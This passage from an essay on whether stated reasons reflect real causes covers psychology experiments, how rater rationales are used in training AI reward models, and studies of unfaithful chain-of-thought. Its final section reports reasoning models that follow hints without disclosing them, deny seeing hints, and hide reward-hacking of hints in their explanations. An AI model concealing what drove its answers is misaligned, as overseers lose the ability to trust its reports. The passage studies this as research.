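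The two sets of findings are therefore compatible. Someone could accurately report caring twice as much about size as about commute without realising that they also slightly favour whatever is on the right. To combine the two methods, Morris and colleagues suggest introducing a subtle visual cue already known to change how people choose between options with several attributes, then checking whether people report the change.

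### How a rater's task compares

People seem to report their weights most accurately when the attributes are separate and visible, and when they pay attention to how they choose. It also helps if they follow a simple, consistent rule and have nothing embarrassing to admit. Few of these conditions hold when people rate two long AI responses.

Without a table, the rater has to judge accuracy, detail and tone while reading, and those judgments can affect one another. A developer could come closer to the conditions in Morris and colleagues' studies by having raters score each quality separately before choosing. But a list of qualities helps only with the causes that are on it. If length isn't listed, a rater who doesn't think of it as a reason may never consider whether it affected their choice, even though it is easy to see.

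Raters make many choices, as Morris and colleagues' participants did, but raters' choices vary more. Someone comparing homes can apply the same rule 100 times, while a rater may go from a poem to a medical question to a piece of code, each of which needs different weights.

Written rationales also differ because they explain a single choice, whereas Morris and colleagues measured whether people knew the weights behind 100 choices taken together. A person could know that size usually mattered most to them and still be wrong about why they picked one particular home. The researchers first asked people to describe in their own words how they had chosen, which is closer to a rationale, but they did not analyse those answers in the paper. Their high correlations come from rating scales and checklists that named every attribute.

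A developer could apply the method directly to raters, but a false report can look true if the statistical model of a rater's choices leaves out a cause. Suppose a rater responds only to length, and longer answers usually contain more detail. A model that includes detail but not length will give detail much of the weight that belongs to length. If the rater says that detail mattered most, that report will look accurate. To separate the two, the developer needs pairs of answers in which length and detail vary independently, such as a concise answer and a padded one with the same facts, and has to ask the rater specifically about length.

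## What giving reasons does to the judgment itself

The studies described so far treat a choice as fixed and test whether the stated reason fits it. But asking for a reason can also change the choice. A company that makes its raters explain their choices may therefore collect different labels than it would have otherwise, and the explanations may fit those labels well because they helped produce them.

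### Jams, courses and posters

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, tested how giving reasons affects judgment by having 49 college students rate strawberry jams. As Newell and Shanks recount in The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, each student tasted five jams of varying quality, as ranked by trained experts. Half the students then wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the other half wrote about why they had chosen their university major. All the students then rated the jams. The ratings correlated 0.55 with the experts' ranking among students who had written about their major, and 0.11, or almost no agreement, among those who had written about the jams.

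In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some first analysed the reasons for their preferences, and others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion (here, student evaluations of the courses) less well than a control group's did. According to Wilson and Schooler, analysing reasons can draw attention to the wrong criteria, whereas rating many attributes can make the options seem more alike. When developers have raters score accuracy, tone and detail separately before choosing between two AI responses, the scores may help raters report what drove their choice. But scoring may also make the responses seem more alike, so that raters miss a difference they would otherwise have noticed.

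Disagreeing with experts about jam is hardly a mistake if you enjoy the jam you picked. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues acknowledged this in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), so they had people judge their own choices. They showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters, two of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and three humorous ones, such as a photograph of a cat perched on a rope. About half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the rest, the control group, wrote about their studies and career plans. Each student then got to choose a poster to take home as a surprise gift. In the control group, 20 of 21 (95%) chose a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 (64%) who had written reasons.

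An average of 25 days later, a caller who did not know the students' groups asked each student about her poster, including whether she had hung it up, how much she liked it and how much money she would want for it. On a standardised scale where 0 is average, the students who had written reasons averaged −0.26 and the others 0.26.

### Drawn to what is easy to say

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their reactions with whatever reasons sound plausible. Wilson and colleagues add that people favour reasons that are easy to put into words. Someone might enjoy a Monet but, when asked to explain her reaction, find it easier to say that a haystack is a boring subject. She then adopts the less favourable attitude that her reasons imply and chooses a poster accordingly. A few weeks later the reasons have faded, she looks at the poster the way she usually looks at art, and she regrets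 choosing it.

The students' written reasons fit this account. They gave about twice as many reasons for liking each humorous poster as for disliking it, although the control group liked these posters much less than the paintings. The attitude implied by a student's reasons also correlated 0.93 with her ratings. Students who had written reasons initially liked the poster they chose about as much as the control group liked theirs, so their disappointment came later.

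These reasons were not necessarily confabulated, since they seem to have helped produce the ratings. Newell and Shanks make a similar point about the jams, where reasons and ratings also agreed closely. They suggest students may have matched the two in order to look consistent. That is less likely for the posters, because the experimenter threw the written reasons away before the students rated anything, and they rated and chose in private.

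The poster study is good evidence that writing reasons lowered students' satisfaction, but weak evidence that it did so by pushing them towards the wrong poster. On that theory, students who wrote reasons but still took a painting should have been as satisfied as control students who took one. Their satisfaction averaged −0.10, compared with 0.23 for the controls. Also, only six of the students who answered the follow-up call had written reasons and taken a humorous poster.

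The jam study has a problem with timing. Most students tasted all five jams before writing about any of them, so they may have fallen back on whatever they could still remember and describe. In an early version, five students wrote about each jam straight after tasting it and agreed more closely with the experts, but five students are too few to show that the timing made the difference.

Wilson's group found similar changes of attitude in several other studies. The psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues made a bolder claim that thinking can harm choices. They reported that 60% of people picked the best of four fictional cars after solving anagrams, compared with 25% of those who had spent the time thinking about the cars. Many researchers, including Newell and Shanks, could not reproduce this result. In a later experiment with almost 400 people, about 60% chose the best option whether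 or not they had been distracted. These failures remove one reason to think that people choose better when they leave the decision to an unconscious process, but they don't count directly against the jam study, which tested the effect of writing reasons, not distraction.

Wilson and colleagues expect giving reasons to do harm only when the reasons that come to mind conflict with a person's first reaction. They doubt that explaining why one likes a can opener would mislead anyone, since there are few plausible reasons and most of them are right. Even a false reason is harmless if it agrees with the feeling. For example, someone who likes a painting and wrongly credits its colours will go on liking it.

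Knowledge may also protect people, because experts' beliefs tend to be consistent with one another. Among students who had taken few art courses, satisfaction averaged −0.54 for those who wrote reasons and 0.21 for those who did not. Among students who had taken more, the averages were −0.02 and 0.14. The sample was small, and the difference between these two gaps was not statistically significant.

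### Explaining a swapped choice

After a swap, people give reasons for an option they have just rejected, so any effect of those reasons on later choices should be easy to see. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) repeated the card trick with 40 people and then had them choose again from the same pairs of faces. People repeated their original choice 93% of the time after an ordinary trial, but only 57% of the time after a swap. At the end of the session, they rated each face separately on a ten-point scale. On average, they rated the face they had first chosen 1.2 points higher than the rejected one in ordinary pairs and 0.2 points higher in swapped pairs, a difference of 0.73 standard deviations.

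These figures include the swaps that people noticed. That makes the comparison fairer, because people may miss swaps mainly when they had little preference. When people missed a swap, they returned to their original choice 44% of the time.

People also spend longer looking at a face when they have to explain choosing it, and familiarity can make a face more attractive. To test whether this explained the effect, the researchers had 20 people spend ten seconds holding the photo of a face they knew they had rejected. These people kept to their original choice 78% of the time, compared with 62% for another 20 who had explained a swapped face. Familiarity therefore doesn't seem to account for the whole effect, though the difference was only just statistically significant.

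Johansson and colleagues could not separate the effect of explaining a choice from the effect of believing one had made it. Even the belief may be unnecessary, since in one experiment in *I Choose, Therefore I Like* (2013), 22 people came to like faces more after choosing them, although they learned before the final rating that their choices had been random.

Political opinions can shift in the same way. Before a Swedish general election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013, *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*) surveyed people on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. They secretly changed some answers to favor the opposing coalition and asked participants to discuss the altered answers. After seeing a summary of their altered scores, as many as 48% of participants were willing to consider switching coalition, whereas polls had found at most 10% of voters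 open to this. The polls surveyed different people, so the gap does not measure how many participants changed their minds. Being willing to consider switching also does not mean that someone would vote for the other coalition.

The result has not held everywhere. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no change in voting intentions in Argentina. *Depolarizing American voters* (2020) found that false feedback made people in the United States see themselves as more open to competing candidates, but it reports only a momentary effect.

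### A week later

Preferences for swapped faces may not last. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) report in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* that the change found in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) had disappeared a week later. In their own study, they found a longer-lasting change in political opinions and varied whether people had to explain the false answer.

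The two experiments, with 140 and 232 people, followed the same steps. Participants marked on a 100-point line how far they agreed with 12 proposals, such as returning Swedish schools to state control. A tablet then showed them four of their answers, two of which it had moved to the other side of the midpoint. All participants had to read out each answer and confirm where they stood, and half also had to explain why. They could correct any of these answers, and they corrected about half of the altered ones. They rated the same proposals on paper a few minutes later, and again after about a week.

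For altered answers that people left uncorrected, the two experiments together give these average shifts towards the false answer:

| What people did with the false answer | Shift after a few minutes | Shift after about a week |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed it | about 20 points | about 10 points |
| Confirmed and explained it | about 30 points | about 20 points |

Opinions that the tablet had not altered hardly moved. A week later, 41% of the altered answers that participants had not corrected in the first experiment, and 47% in the second, were still on the opposite side of the midpoint from where they began. The figures for unaltered answers were 12% and 17%.

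Explaining a false answer therefore seems to add about 10 points to the shift, with a 95% interval from 3 to 16. It isn't clear why. People may treat their own arguments as further evidence of what they believe, or feel committed to a view once they have defended it aloud. The length of the explanation did not affect the shift in uncorrected answers.

The two groups are also less comparable than the table suggests, because people who had to explain corrected more of the altered answers (53% against 44% in the first experiment and 56% against 46% in the second). The answers left uncorrected in each group may therefore come from different kinds of people, or reflect opinions of different strength. When Strandberg and colleagues counted every altered answer, corrected or not, the shift a few minutes later was only about 3 points larger with explaining, a difference indistinguishable from zero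 in both experiments.

Having to explain may have helped some people catch the error while making others more committed to it. The researchers did not find the difference in correction rates statistically significant in either experiment, but it fits their informal observation that some participants began arguing for the false position, then backtracked and corrected it.

### When having to justify an answer helps

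People who demand a justification usually hope it will catch errors, and research on accountability shows that whether it does depends on timing. In *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions* (1983), the psychologist Philip Tetlock had people read conflicting evidence from a murder case. Those who did not expect to justify their judgment gave too much weight to whatever they read first. Those who learned before reading that they would have to justify it avoided this mistake, but learning it afterwards did not help.

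Lerner and Tetlock reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They concluded that people think more self-critically if they know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience also has to be well informed and care about accuracy. People who know the audience's views tend to drift towards them, and people who have already committed themselves tend to defend their decision.

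Requiring reasons has also improved paid labelling work. McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, collected about 10,000 of online workers' judgments of whether web pages were relevant to a search. Workers who had to support their judgment with an excerpt from the page gave more reliable answers, and once they had some experience they took no longer than other workers. Part of the gain might come from careless workers choosing tasks with less typing instead.

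Such an excerpt differs from a student's notes on a poster because looking for a supporting passage checks the answer. A worker who can't find one has grounds to reconsider, but no passage can settle whether a Monet poster is nicer to live with than a poster of a cat on a rope. It is also easy to point to what makes a page relevant, while much of a painting's appeal is hard to describe.

### When to ask a rater for a reason

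People who compare AI responses make both kinds of judgment. If the question is which response has the wrong dose or the broken code, a developer should ask raters for evidence before they give a label, and tell them from the start that someone will check the evidence. Quoting the faulty sentence would be enough.

When raters judge which poem is more moving or which reply sounds kinder, it is safer to record the label first and ask for a reason afterwards, if at all, so that giving a reason can't affect the first label. Locking that label would stop raters from fixing mistakes they notice while explaining it, so a developer can let them revise it and keep both versions.

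Asking raters for reasons before they judge might also favour long answers, because detail is easier to name as a merit than wit or economy. This is a guess, since none of these experiments used AI responses, and the effect could be the opposite. Wilson and colleagues accept that analysing reasons can help when someone's first reaction is undesirable, such as prejudice. A rater who is at first drawn to a padded or flattering answer may like it less when trying to say what is good about it.

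Giving a reason may also affect later labels. A rater who has just praised one response for its detail might look for detail in the next pair, even if the software locked the first label before asking for the reason. A developer can test for these effects by having a randomly chosen half of the raters write reasons, then comparing the two groups' labels. On factual questions, the developer can check which group's labels match the known answers more often. On matters of taste, the developer can have everyone judge some of the same pairs again a few weeks later, without asking for reasons, and check which group's first labels match its later ones more often.

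## Written reasons and critiques in human feedback

Developers can use raters' written reasons and critiques to add training text to each preference label, to train one model to criticise responses and another to revise them, or to grade the critiques that a reward model writes.

### Reasons attached to labels

Developers already have large collections of raters' reasons. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries. Raters explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons. One rater said they liked a response for its measured advice and for recognising that children develop at their own pace. Human auditors reviewed the explanations for quality. An auditor can spot a careless explanation, but can't tell from the text whether it gives the real reason for the choice.

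The simplest way to train on such text is to put the reason in front of the response. Ordinary DPO makes a language model more likely to produce the preferred response and less likely to produce the rejected one. With reasons attached, the model would learn to produce those too. *PALMs* (2026), which trains a separate model of people's preferences for each country, avoids this by calculating the training error only on the responses, although each training pair also includes a reason for choosing one response and a reason for rejecting the other. The paper argues that several reasons are equally plausible for any choice, so training on their wording would fit the model to arbitrary explanations.

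The reasons can still mislead the model, because it predicts each answer from an input that includes the reason. If "more accurate" regularly comes before the longer answer, the model can learn to associate that phrase with longer answers.

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* goes further and draws conclusions from what people leave out. In its example, someone gathers mushrooms that differ in colour, shape and weight. If they say they prefer one for its colour and shape, the method infers that weight may not matter to them. That is a reasonable guess with three visible attributes, given how well Morris and colleagues' participants reported how much each attribute influenced their choices. But it would be a poor guess for AI responses. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers never mentioned position, even though it affected their choices, and a rater who doesn't mention length may likewise have been influenced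 by it.

### Critiques and edits that improve a response

At the chip company NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, recruited more than 7,000 people to write critiques and edits, and trained two models on the results:

1. Three to five people each wrote 50–250 words on how helpful a response was. The researchers kept the three critiques that agreed most on the overall verdict.
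2. Other people edited the response to address the critiques and summarised their changes.
3. A feedback model learned to write critiques like the human ones, using 81,642 responses.
4. An edit model learned to produce the edited response from the original and its critiques, using 14,461 responses.

To answer a prompt, the system has one model draft a response, the feedback model criticise it and the edit model revise it. In March 2025 the system scored 92.7 on Arena Hard, a test with difficult prompts, compared with 92.3 for DeepSeek R1 and 90.4 for OpenAI's o1-preview. The system also gained from producing many drafts and revisions, so the score does not measure the value of the human critiques alone.

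Having an editor revise a response based on a critique tests whether the critique is specific enough to act on. A vague critique gives the editor nothing to change, though a mistaken one can still make the response worse. At first, many editors ignored the critiques and changed whatever they thought needed changing. These edits shortened the responses by 122 characters on average, and the researchers suspect this was because deleting text took less work. They had the edits redone, then trained a model to tell the bad edits from the good ones. They also used a language model to check whether the editor's summary addressed each critique, and dropped the critiques it did not address.

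None of this depends on why the first group liked or disliked a response. If someone disliked an answer for its tone but pointed out a real bug in its code, the editor can still fix the bug.

### Critiques that train a reward model

A generative reward model writes a critique of two responses and then names the better one. Developers usually train it by rewarding verdicts that match the preference labels. A model that guesses will be right about half the time, so this training also rewards bad critiques that happen to come before a correct verdict.

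Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared models' critiques with human ones from HelpSteer3 to measure how often a correct verdict comes with a flawed critique. This happened in 26% of correct verdicts for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small reward model. In one example, a person noted that an answer wrongly blamed the French Revolution mainly on Louis XVI's weakness. The model picked the other answer but said both were factually correct.

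The researchers counted a critique as flawed if it shared too few of the person's main points, so a model that found a different but real fault would also have failed. They tested the measure on 49 critiques they had labelled by hand, and it matched their labels on 45. When they asked the same language model directly whether each critique was sound, its answers matched their labels on 36.

They then added a bonus to the training reward. A wrong verdict earns nothing, a correct verdict earns 1, and a correct verdict with a critique that matches the human one earns more. For pairs without a human critique, a second model predicts the bonus. Across seven tests, a small reward model averaged 63.4% accuracy with the bonus and 61.6% without it. (The paper gives the first figure as 64.8%, which does not match the seven scores it lists.)

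The researchers also used each reward model to train a language model. The language model trained with the critique-based reward model won 52% of comparisons, lost 39%, and wrote shorter answers. Human critiques therefore don't necessarily pass on a preference for length, and may counteract one.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, used human reasons more selectively. They had a language model break each reason into separate points, keep those that cited concrete evidence and discard generic remarks. They scored a correct verdict by how well its reasons matched these points and gave a wrong verdict zero, so a correct verdict that matched none of the points also earned nothing. Average accuracy on two tests rose from 76.8% with labels alone to 82.9% for one model, and from 80.3% to 84.6% for a larger one.

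Training on labels alone also made the model's written reasons worse. Before training, 18% of the smaller points in its critiques praised one response without comparing it with the other. Training on labels raised this to 62%, while also rewarding the model for matching the human points cut it to almost zero. The labels were still needed, because when the model was rewarded only for matching the human points, it gave verdicts that contradicted its own critiques.

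Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, tried to get more out of a limited supply of critiques. Only 12,000 of their 60,000 training pairs had one. From these, a model learned to write a checklist of points that a good critique of any given pair should cover. A second model marks each point as matched, missing or misstated, and a formula turns the counts into a score:

score = 2 × matched / (2 × matched + missing + 2 × misstated)

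A critique that matches two of four points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 4/7, or 0.57. If it had left out the point it got wrong, it would have scored 4/6, or 0.67, so a false statement lowers the score more than an omission does.

| Training method | Average accuracy, smaller model | Average accuracy, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitating human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
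| Labels alone | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Rewarding rationale consistency | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| Rewarding similarity to human critiques | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH's checklists | 69.2% | 70.3% |

The fourth and fifth methods follow the two approaches just described, and they did slightly worse than labels alone or only a little better. The comparison is somewhat unfair to rationale consistency, which could use only the 12,000 pairs with human critiques. Still, the results suggest that the gains depend heavily on how developers use the critiques.

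When scoring, all three projects treat the human critique as correct without checking it against the responses. Removing generic remarks helps, but specific false claims can remain. A reward model would get credit for repeating the false claim about Lucifer that one of Wu's raters praised.

### What predicts the labels

Researchers can also ignore raters' explanations and look for features of the responses that predict the raters' choices. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) did this in an early study, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. One group of people scored the overall quality of AI outputs, and another marked ten types of error. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most. Factual errors and statements that misrepresented the request had much less effect.

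They then told models to answer either assertively or cautiously, and compared raters' error marks with their own careful marking of 300 examples for each type of error. Raters missed many factual errors, and more of them in assertive answers. Like Bortolotti's Sylvia, a rater could therefore choose a confident answer because it seemed accurate, even though it contained a mistake.

Length is another well-known influence on people's choices, so Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) held it constant in *What's In My Human Feedback?* while they searched seven datasets for other influences. Their software represents the difference between two responses as a list of numbers and learns 32 recurring patterns in those differences, about four of which are present in a typical pair. A language model describes each pattern in words, and a statistical model estimates how the pattern relates to people's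 choices. Findeis et al. (2025) had a similar aim in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, but used language models to compress the labels into written principles.

On LMArena, where visitors vote between models' answers, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, while headings, lists and bold text raised it by 19. In the Community Alignment data, an optimistic answer that left out criticism gained 12 points. That fits the concern that training on human preferences makes models sycophantic, a link Movva and colleagues credit to Sharma et al. Reddit users, however, tended to prefer critical answers.

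Movva and colleagues point out that a feature can predict labels without having caused them. In the Community Alignment data, responses that mentioned environmental sustainability had a 34-point lower chance of winning. After reading examples, the researchers concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to what people had asked. Hostility to environmentalism was a less likely explanation, because three-quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A rater's note that the answer "went off topic" would help an analyst interpret the statistics, though it would not prove what caused the choice.

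Movva and colleagues compared their features with raters' own explanations. They took 5,000 pairs from Community Alignment and asked a language model whether each explanation matched any of the features on which the two responses differed. The model found a match in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen features that were absent from the pair.

This is good evidence that the explanations often describe real differences between the responses, but it doesn't test whether those differences drove the choice. If a rater picked an answer for its length and then praised its practical advice, the explanation would count as a match as long as the answer did give more practical advice. A plausible reason written by an outsider who saw the pair and the label might also match. To learn whether raters know more about their choices than an outsider could infer, researchers would need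 to collect outsiders' reasons too, as Nisbett and Wilson did.

Counting the reasons people give can mislead in another way. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected labels with short justifications for 40,476 pairs. They searched these justifications, and those in the older HelpSteer2 dataset, for words such as "accurate" and "detailed".

| Topic of the keywords | HelpSteer3-Preference | HelpSteer2 |
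|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 49.4% | 67.7% |
| Clarity and coherence | 49.5% | 66.5% |
| Length and detail | 31.2% | 46.5% |
| Average length of a justification | 215 characters | 483 characters |

This doesn't show that raters had stopped caring about correctness, because the newer guidelines limited them to one or two sentences, which left less room to mention anything. The guidelines also banned phrases such as "I think that" and required raters to start by stating which response was better. Justifications written this way describe the responses but contain little information about the rater, so they are more useful as critiques than as evidence of what caused the label.

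### How a bias towards length survives training

When an annotator's critique names an error, anyone can check whether the response contains it, even if the annotator chose the label for another reason. But if an annotator writes "it is more accurate" about a response they preferred for its length, a developer who accepts that reason may teach a model the wrong criterion.

Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of medical answers. Exactly one answer in each pair contains a factual error, and the longer answer is correct in half of the pairs. Raters pick the longer answer in 90% of the pairs where it is correct and in 60% of the pairs where it is wrong. They always write "it is more accurate".

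Suppose a reward model is trained only on the labels and can detect both length and accuracy. It would fit the labels best by adding about 1.3 to an answer's score for being longer and 0.9 for being correct. The longer answer would then have a 90% chance of being preferred when it is correct (1.3 + 0.9 = 2.2) and a 60% chance when it is wrong (1.3 − 0.9 = 0.4). The reward model would therefore score a long wrong answer above a short correct one.

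Adding the rationales doesn't help, because the same words appear under every label, whether or not the answer deserves them. A generative reward model would still favour length, but would write "more accurate" before choosing the long wrong answer. Its critiques would make the bias harder to spot.

The problem gets worse if the developer uses the rationales to train a separate accuracy score. Raters called the longer answer more accurate in 75% of pairs, but it was more accurate in only 50%. The new score would reward length as if it were accuracy, so a developer who gave it more weight to reduce errors would get longer answers instead.

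Now suppose raters must quote an error in the answer they reject, and a second person checks it. In 350 pairs, the rater rejected the correct answer, so there is no error to quote and the critique fails the check. In the other 650 pairs, the rater chose the correct answer. But in 450 of those, the chosen answer was also the longer one, because raters rejected wrong answers more often when those answers were short. A reward model that is bad at checking facts could still do fairly well on these 650 pairs by preferring the longer answer.

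Raters can remove this remaining bias by looking for errors in both answers, whichever they prefer.

| What the developer trains on | Usable pairs | Favour the correct answer | Favour the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 1,000 | 65% | 75% |
| "More accurate", taken as fact | 1,000 | 65% | 75% |
| Checked errors in the rejected answer | 650 | 100% | 69% |
| Checked errors in both answers | 1,000 | 100% | 50% |

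The last two rows assume that people find every error and that the checkers never make mistakes. Hosking and colleagues' raters missed errors even when looking for them, especially in assertive prose, so real critiques would do worse than these rows show. Checking also cannot determine which of two poems is more moving.

### Whether the stated reason is a better target

A defender of rationales could reply that developers shouldn't want to copy whatever swayed the raters. A rater who writes "more accurate" has at least revealed what they think the choice should depend on. If they learned that padding had influenced them, they would probably stand by accuracy and want to take back the label. On this view, a confabulated rationale is still a good instruction for developers, even though it misreports why the rater made the choice.

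This argument is strong, and some evidence supports it. Reward models improved when developers trained them to match people's concrete written points as well as their labels. In NVIDIA's guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, helpfulness comes first, then correctness, then clarity, and length should rarely affect the ranking directly. Someone who follows those rules judges by a standard rather than on impulse, which is often what developers want.

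But raters can endorse accuracy as the standard and still misjudge it. In the example, every rater endorsed accuracy, yet they were wrong about which answer was more accurate 35% of the time. Developers can accept the raters' standard but need to measure accuracy some other way, for instance with fact-checkers.

Raters may also take their stated standards from the developer's guidelines. People who have just read that correctness matters more than length know which reason is expected of them. NVIDIA's guidelines for code told raters to consider whether the code had enough comments, and 38.0% of their justifications for code mentioned length or detail, compared with 31.3% for general prompts. The researchers think the guidelines probably explain the difference. The instruction may have changed what raters valued or only what they wrote, and the justifications aren't enough to tell which.

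The poster study suggests that, in matters of taste, the standard people state may not be the one they are happiest with later. A developer who trains a model on people's stated criteria for a good story could run into the same problem.

Developers could test the reply by telling raters that length had affected their choices, showing them versions of the same answers with equal length, and asking whether they wanted to change any labels. If raters consistently chose the labels that fit their written reasons, and still did so weeks later without a reminder, the reasons would be the better target for that kind of question.

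### Safeguards for labelling

Wu recommends that raters set explicit criteria before they commit to a choice. Reward models trained on HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset that used fixed criteria, scored about 10 percentage points higher than the best earlier models on two tests. This is only weak evidence that the criteria helped, because the dataset also had specialist raters and harder, more varied prompts.

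Raters' judgments on one criterion can also influence their judgments on another, even when they score each separately. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also judged it less factual, even though the instructions were to judge facts independently of the prompt. The students who disliked the cold instructor's accent made a similar mistake. Clear definitions and training may reduce this problem.

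Asking for quotations has better support, from McDonnell and colleagues' experiment with search results. Software can confirm that a quoted sentence appears in the response, and a person can then check whether it is wrong. Quotations would also have exposed many of Wu's swaps, because the praised sentence would have come from the response that the label rejected. They work less well for omissions, because a rater can't quote a missing warning. Even when a rater quotes a real error, that error may not be what decided the choice.

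*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* repeats a claim from earlier research that asking for reasons makes raters more careful, but doesn't test it. The accountability experiments suggest telling raters, before they start reading, that someone will check their evidence. The HelpSteer2 team already had the staff to check evidence, since at least two people reviewed every annotation.

Showing raters the same pair more than once, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, reveals unstable labels, and planting mistakes reveals inattention. Raters in Hosking and colleagues' study scored an answer to the wrong prompt below the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. They still missed factual errors in assertive answers, so passing an attention check is weak evidence that a rater's "accurate" label can be trusted.

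Swapping the order of the responses reveals more about the effect of position than averaging scores over a whole dataset. In HelpSteer3-Preference, scores run from −3 (favoring the first response) to 3 (favoring the second). The overall average was −0.003 because small leanings in opposite directions cancelled out. The average was −0.128 for code and slightly above zero for the other three categories. These leanings may reflect which models' answers happened to come first, and only swapping the order could show whether they do.

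Agreement between raters can be just as misleading. HelpSteer3-Preference reports an agreement score of 0.89, where 1 is perfect, but the researchers calculated it after keeping only the three most similar judgments of each pair of responses and removing pairs with large disagreements. This filtering removes careless outliers, but if most raters favour longer answers, it may also remove the judgment of a rater who noticed an error in the longer one.

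Developers could have AI models write critiques to help raters find errors, but even incorrect critiques may influence raters. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people rated how plausible answers were, with or without arguments written by a language model. Reading an argument against an answer lowered the answer's average rating in 69% of cases on one set of questions and 33% on another. It would be safer to record the rater's own judgment first, then show the AI's critique with the sentence it refers to.

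Raters could pass most of these checks and still share a preference for length. They might label a pair the same way every time, whichever answer comes first, agree with one another, and quote real errors from the shorter answers. A developer can test for this bias by having raters compare concise answers with padded copies of them. If raters prefer the padded copy and call it more accurate, both the label and the reason are wrong.

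## Experiments that change a cause models do not mention

Researchers can test a language model's explanations much as Nisbett and Wilson tested people's. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with a cue that should make no difference, such as a hint that one of the options is right. If the answer changes to match the cue, they check whether the model's explanation mentions the cue.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). One of their cues was the position of the right answer. Prompts for multiple-choice tests often begin with a few solved examples, and the researchers reordered the options in these so that the answer was always A, which made models more likely to choose A on the next question. The models then argued for whatever option was listed as A and, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), did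 not mention the cue. As in the stocking study, position influenced the choice, but the stated reasons were about the merits of what was chosen.

### How often reasoning models disclose a hint

A reasoning model works through a question step by step in a long written chain of thought before it answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave two such models six kinds of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a lack of space does not explain the omissions. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which reasoning models denied seeing any hint while using one.

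Chen and colleagues also found that when they rewarded models for their final answers, disclosure rose only modestly and then levelled off. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young tried similar hints on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model gave the hinted answer only when the hint was present. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the model's reasoning acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint.

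| What the hint told the model | Answers it changed | Share disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

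Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably disclose more. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that the rate was higher because the hints were more explicit, the standard for disclosure was looser, and the model may have changed. A model's disclosure rate on one test is therefore not a general measure of its candour.

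The measured rate of disclosure depends heavily on what counts as disclosure. A second method, which began by searching for phrases such as "the professor believes", put disclosure of the professor's hint at 97.3%. Most of the reasoning probably mentioned the professor, but only about half of it presented his opinion as a reason for the answer. Similarly, people in Latané and Darley's experiments knew that other bystanders were there but denied that this had affected them.

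Some apparent omissions may be random switches, which would leave the model with nothing to disclose. As a sixth hint, Young moved the target answer to the first position without adding any text, and models switched to it only 186 times. Some of those switches may themselves have been random. If chance produced 186 switches under every hint, it would account for more than a quarter of the 650 cases in the first row of the table.

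Tests with wrong hints may also make models look more open about what influenced them than they usually are, because many cues in ordinary use point to the right answer. In a study by Cornish and Rogers that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model that follows a correct hint can usually find a sound argument for the answer, so nothing in its reasoning looks out of place.

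Users often see only the final reply, which usually doesn't mention the hint. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they had recognised. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for a choice between four options, and a short reply had little room for reasons. Several newer commercial models show only a summary of their reasoning, which limits what outsiders can test. A test like this also has few cases to count if a model rarely follows wrong hints.

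### What a missing hint shows

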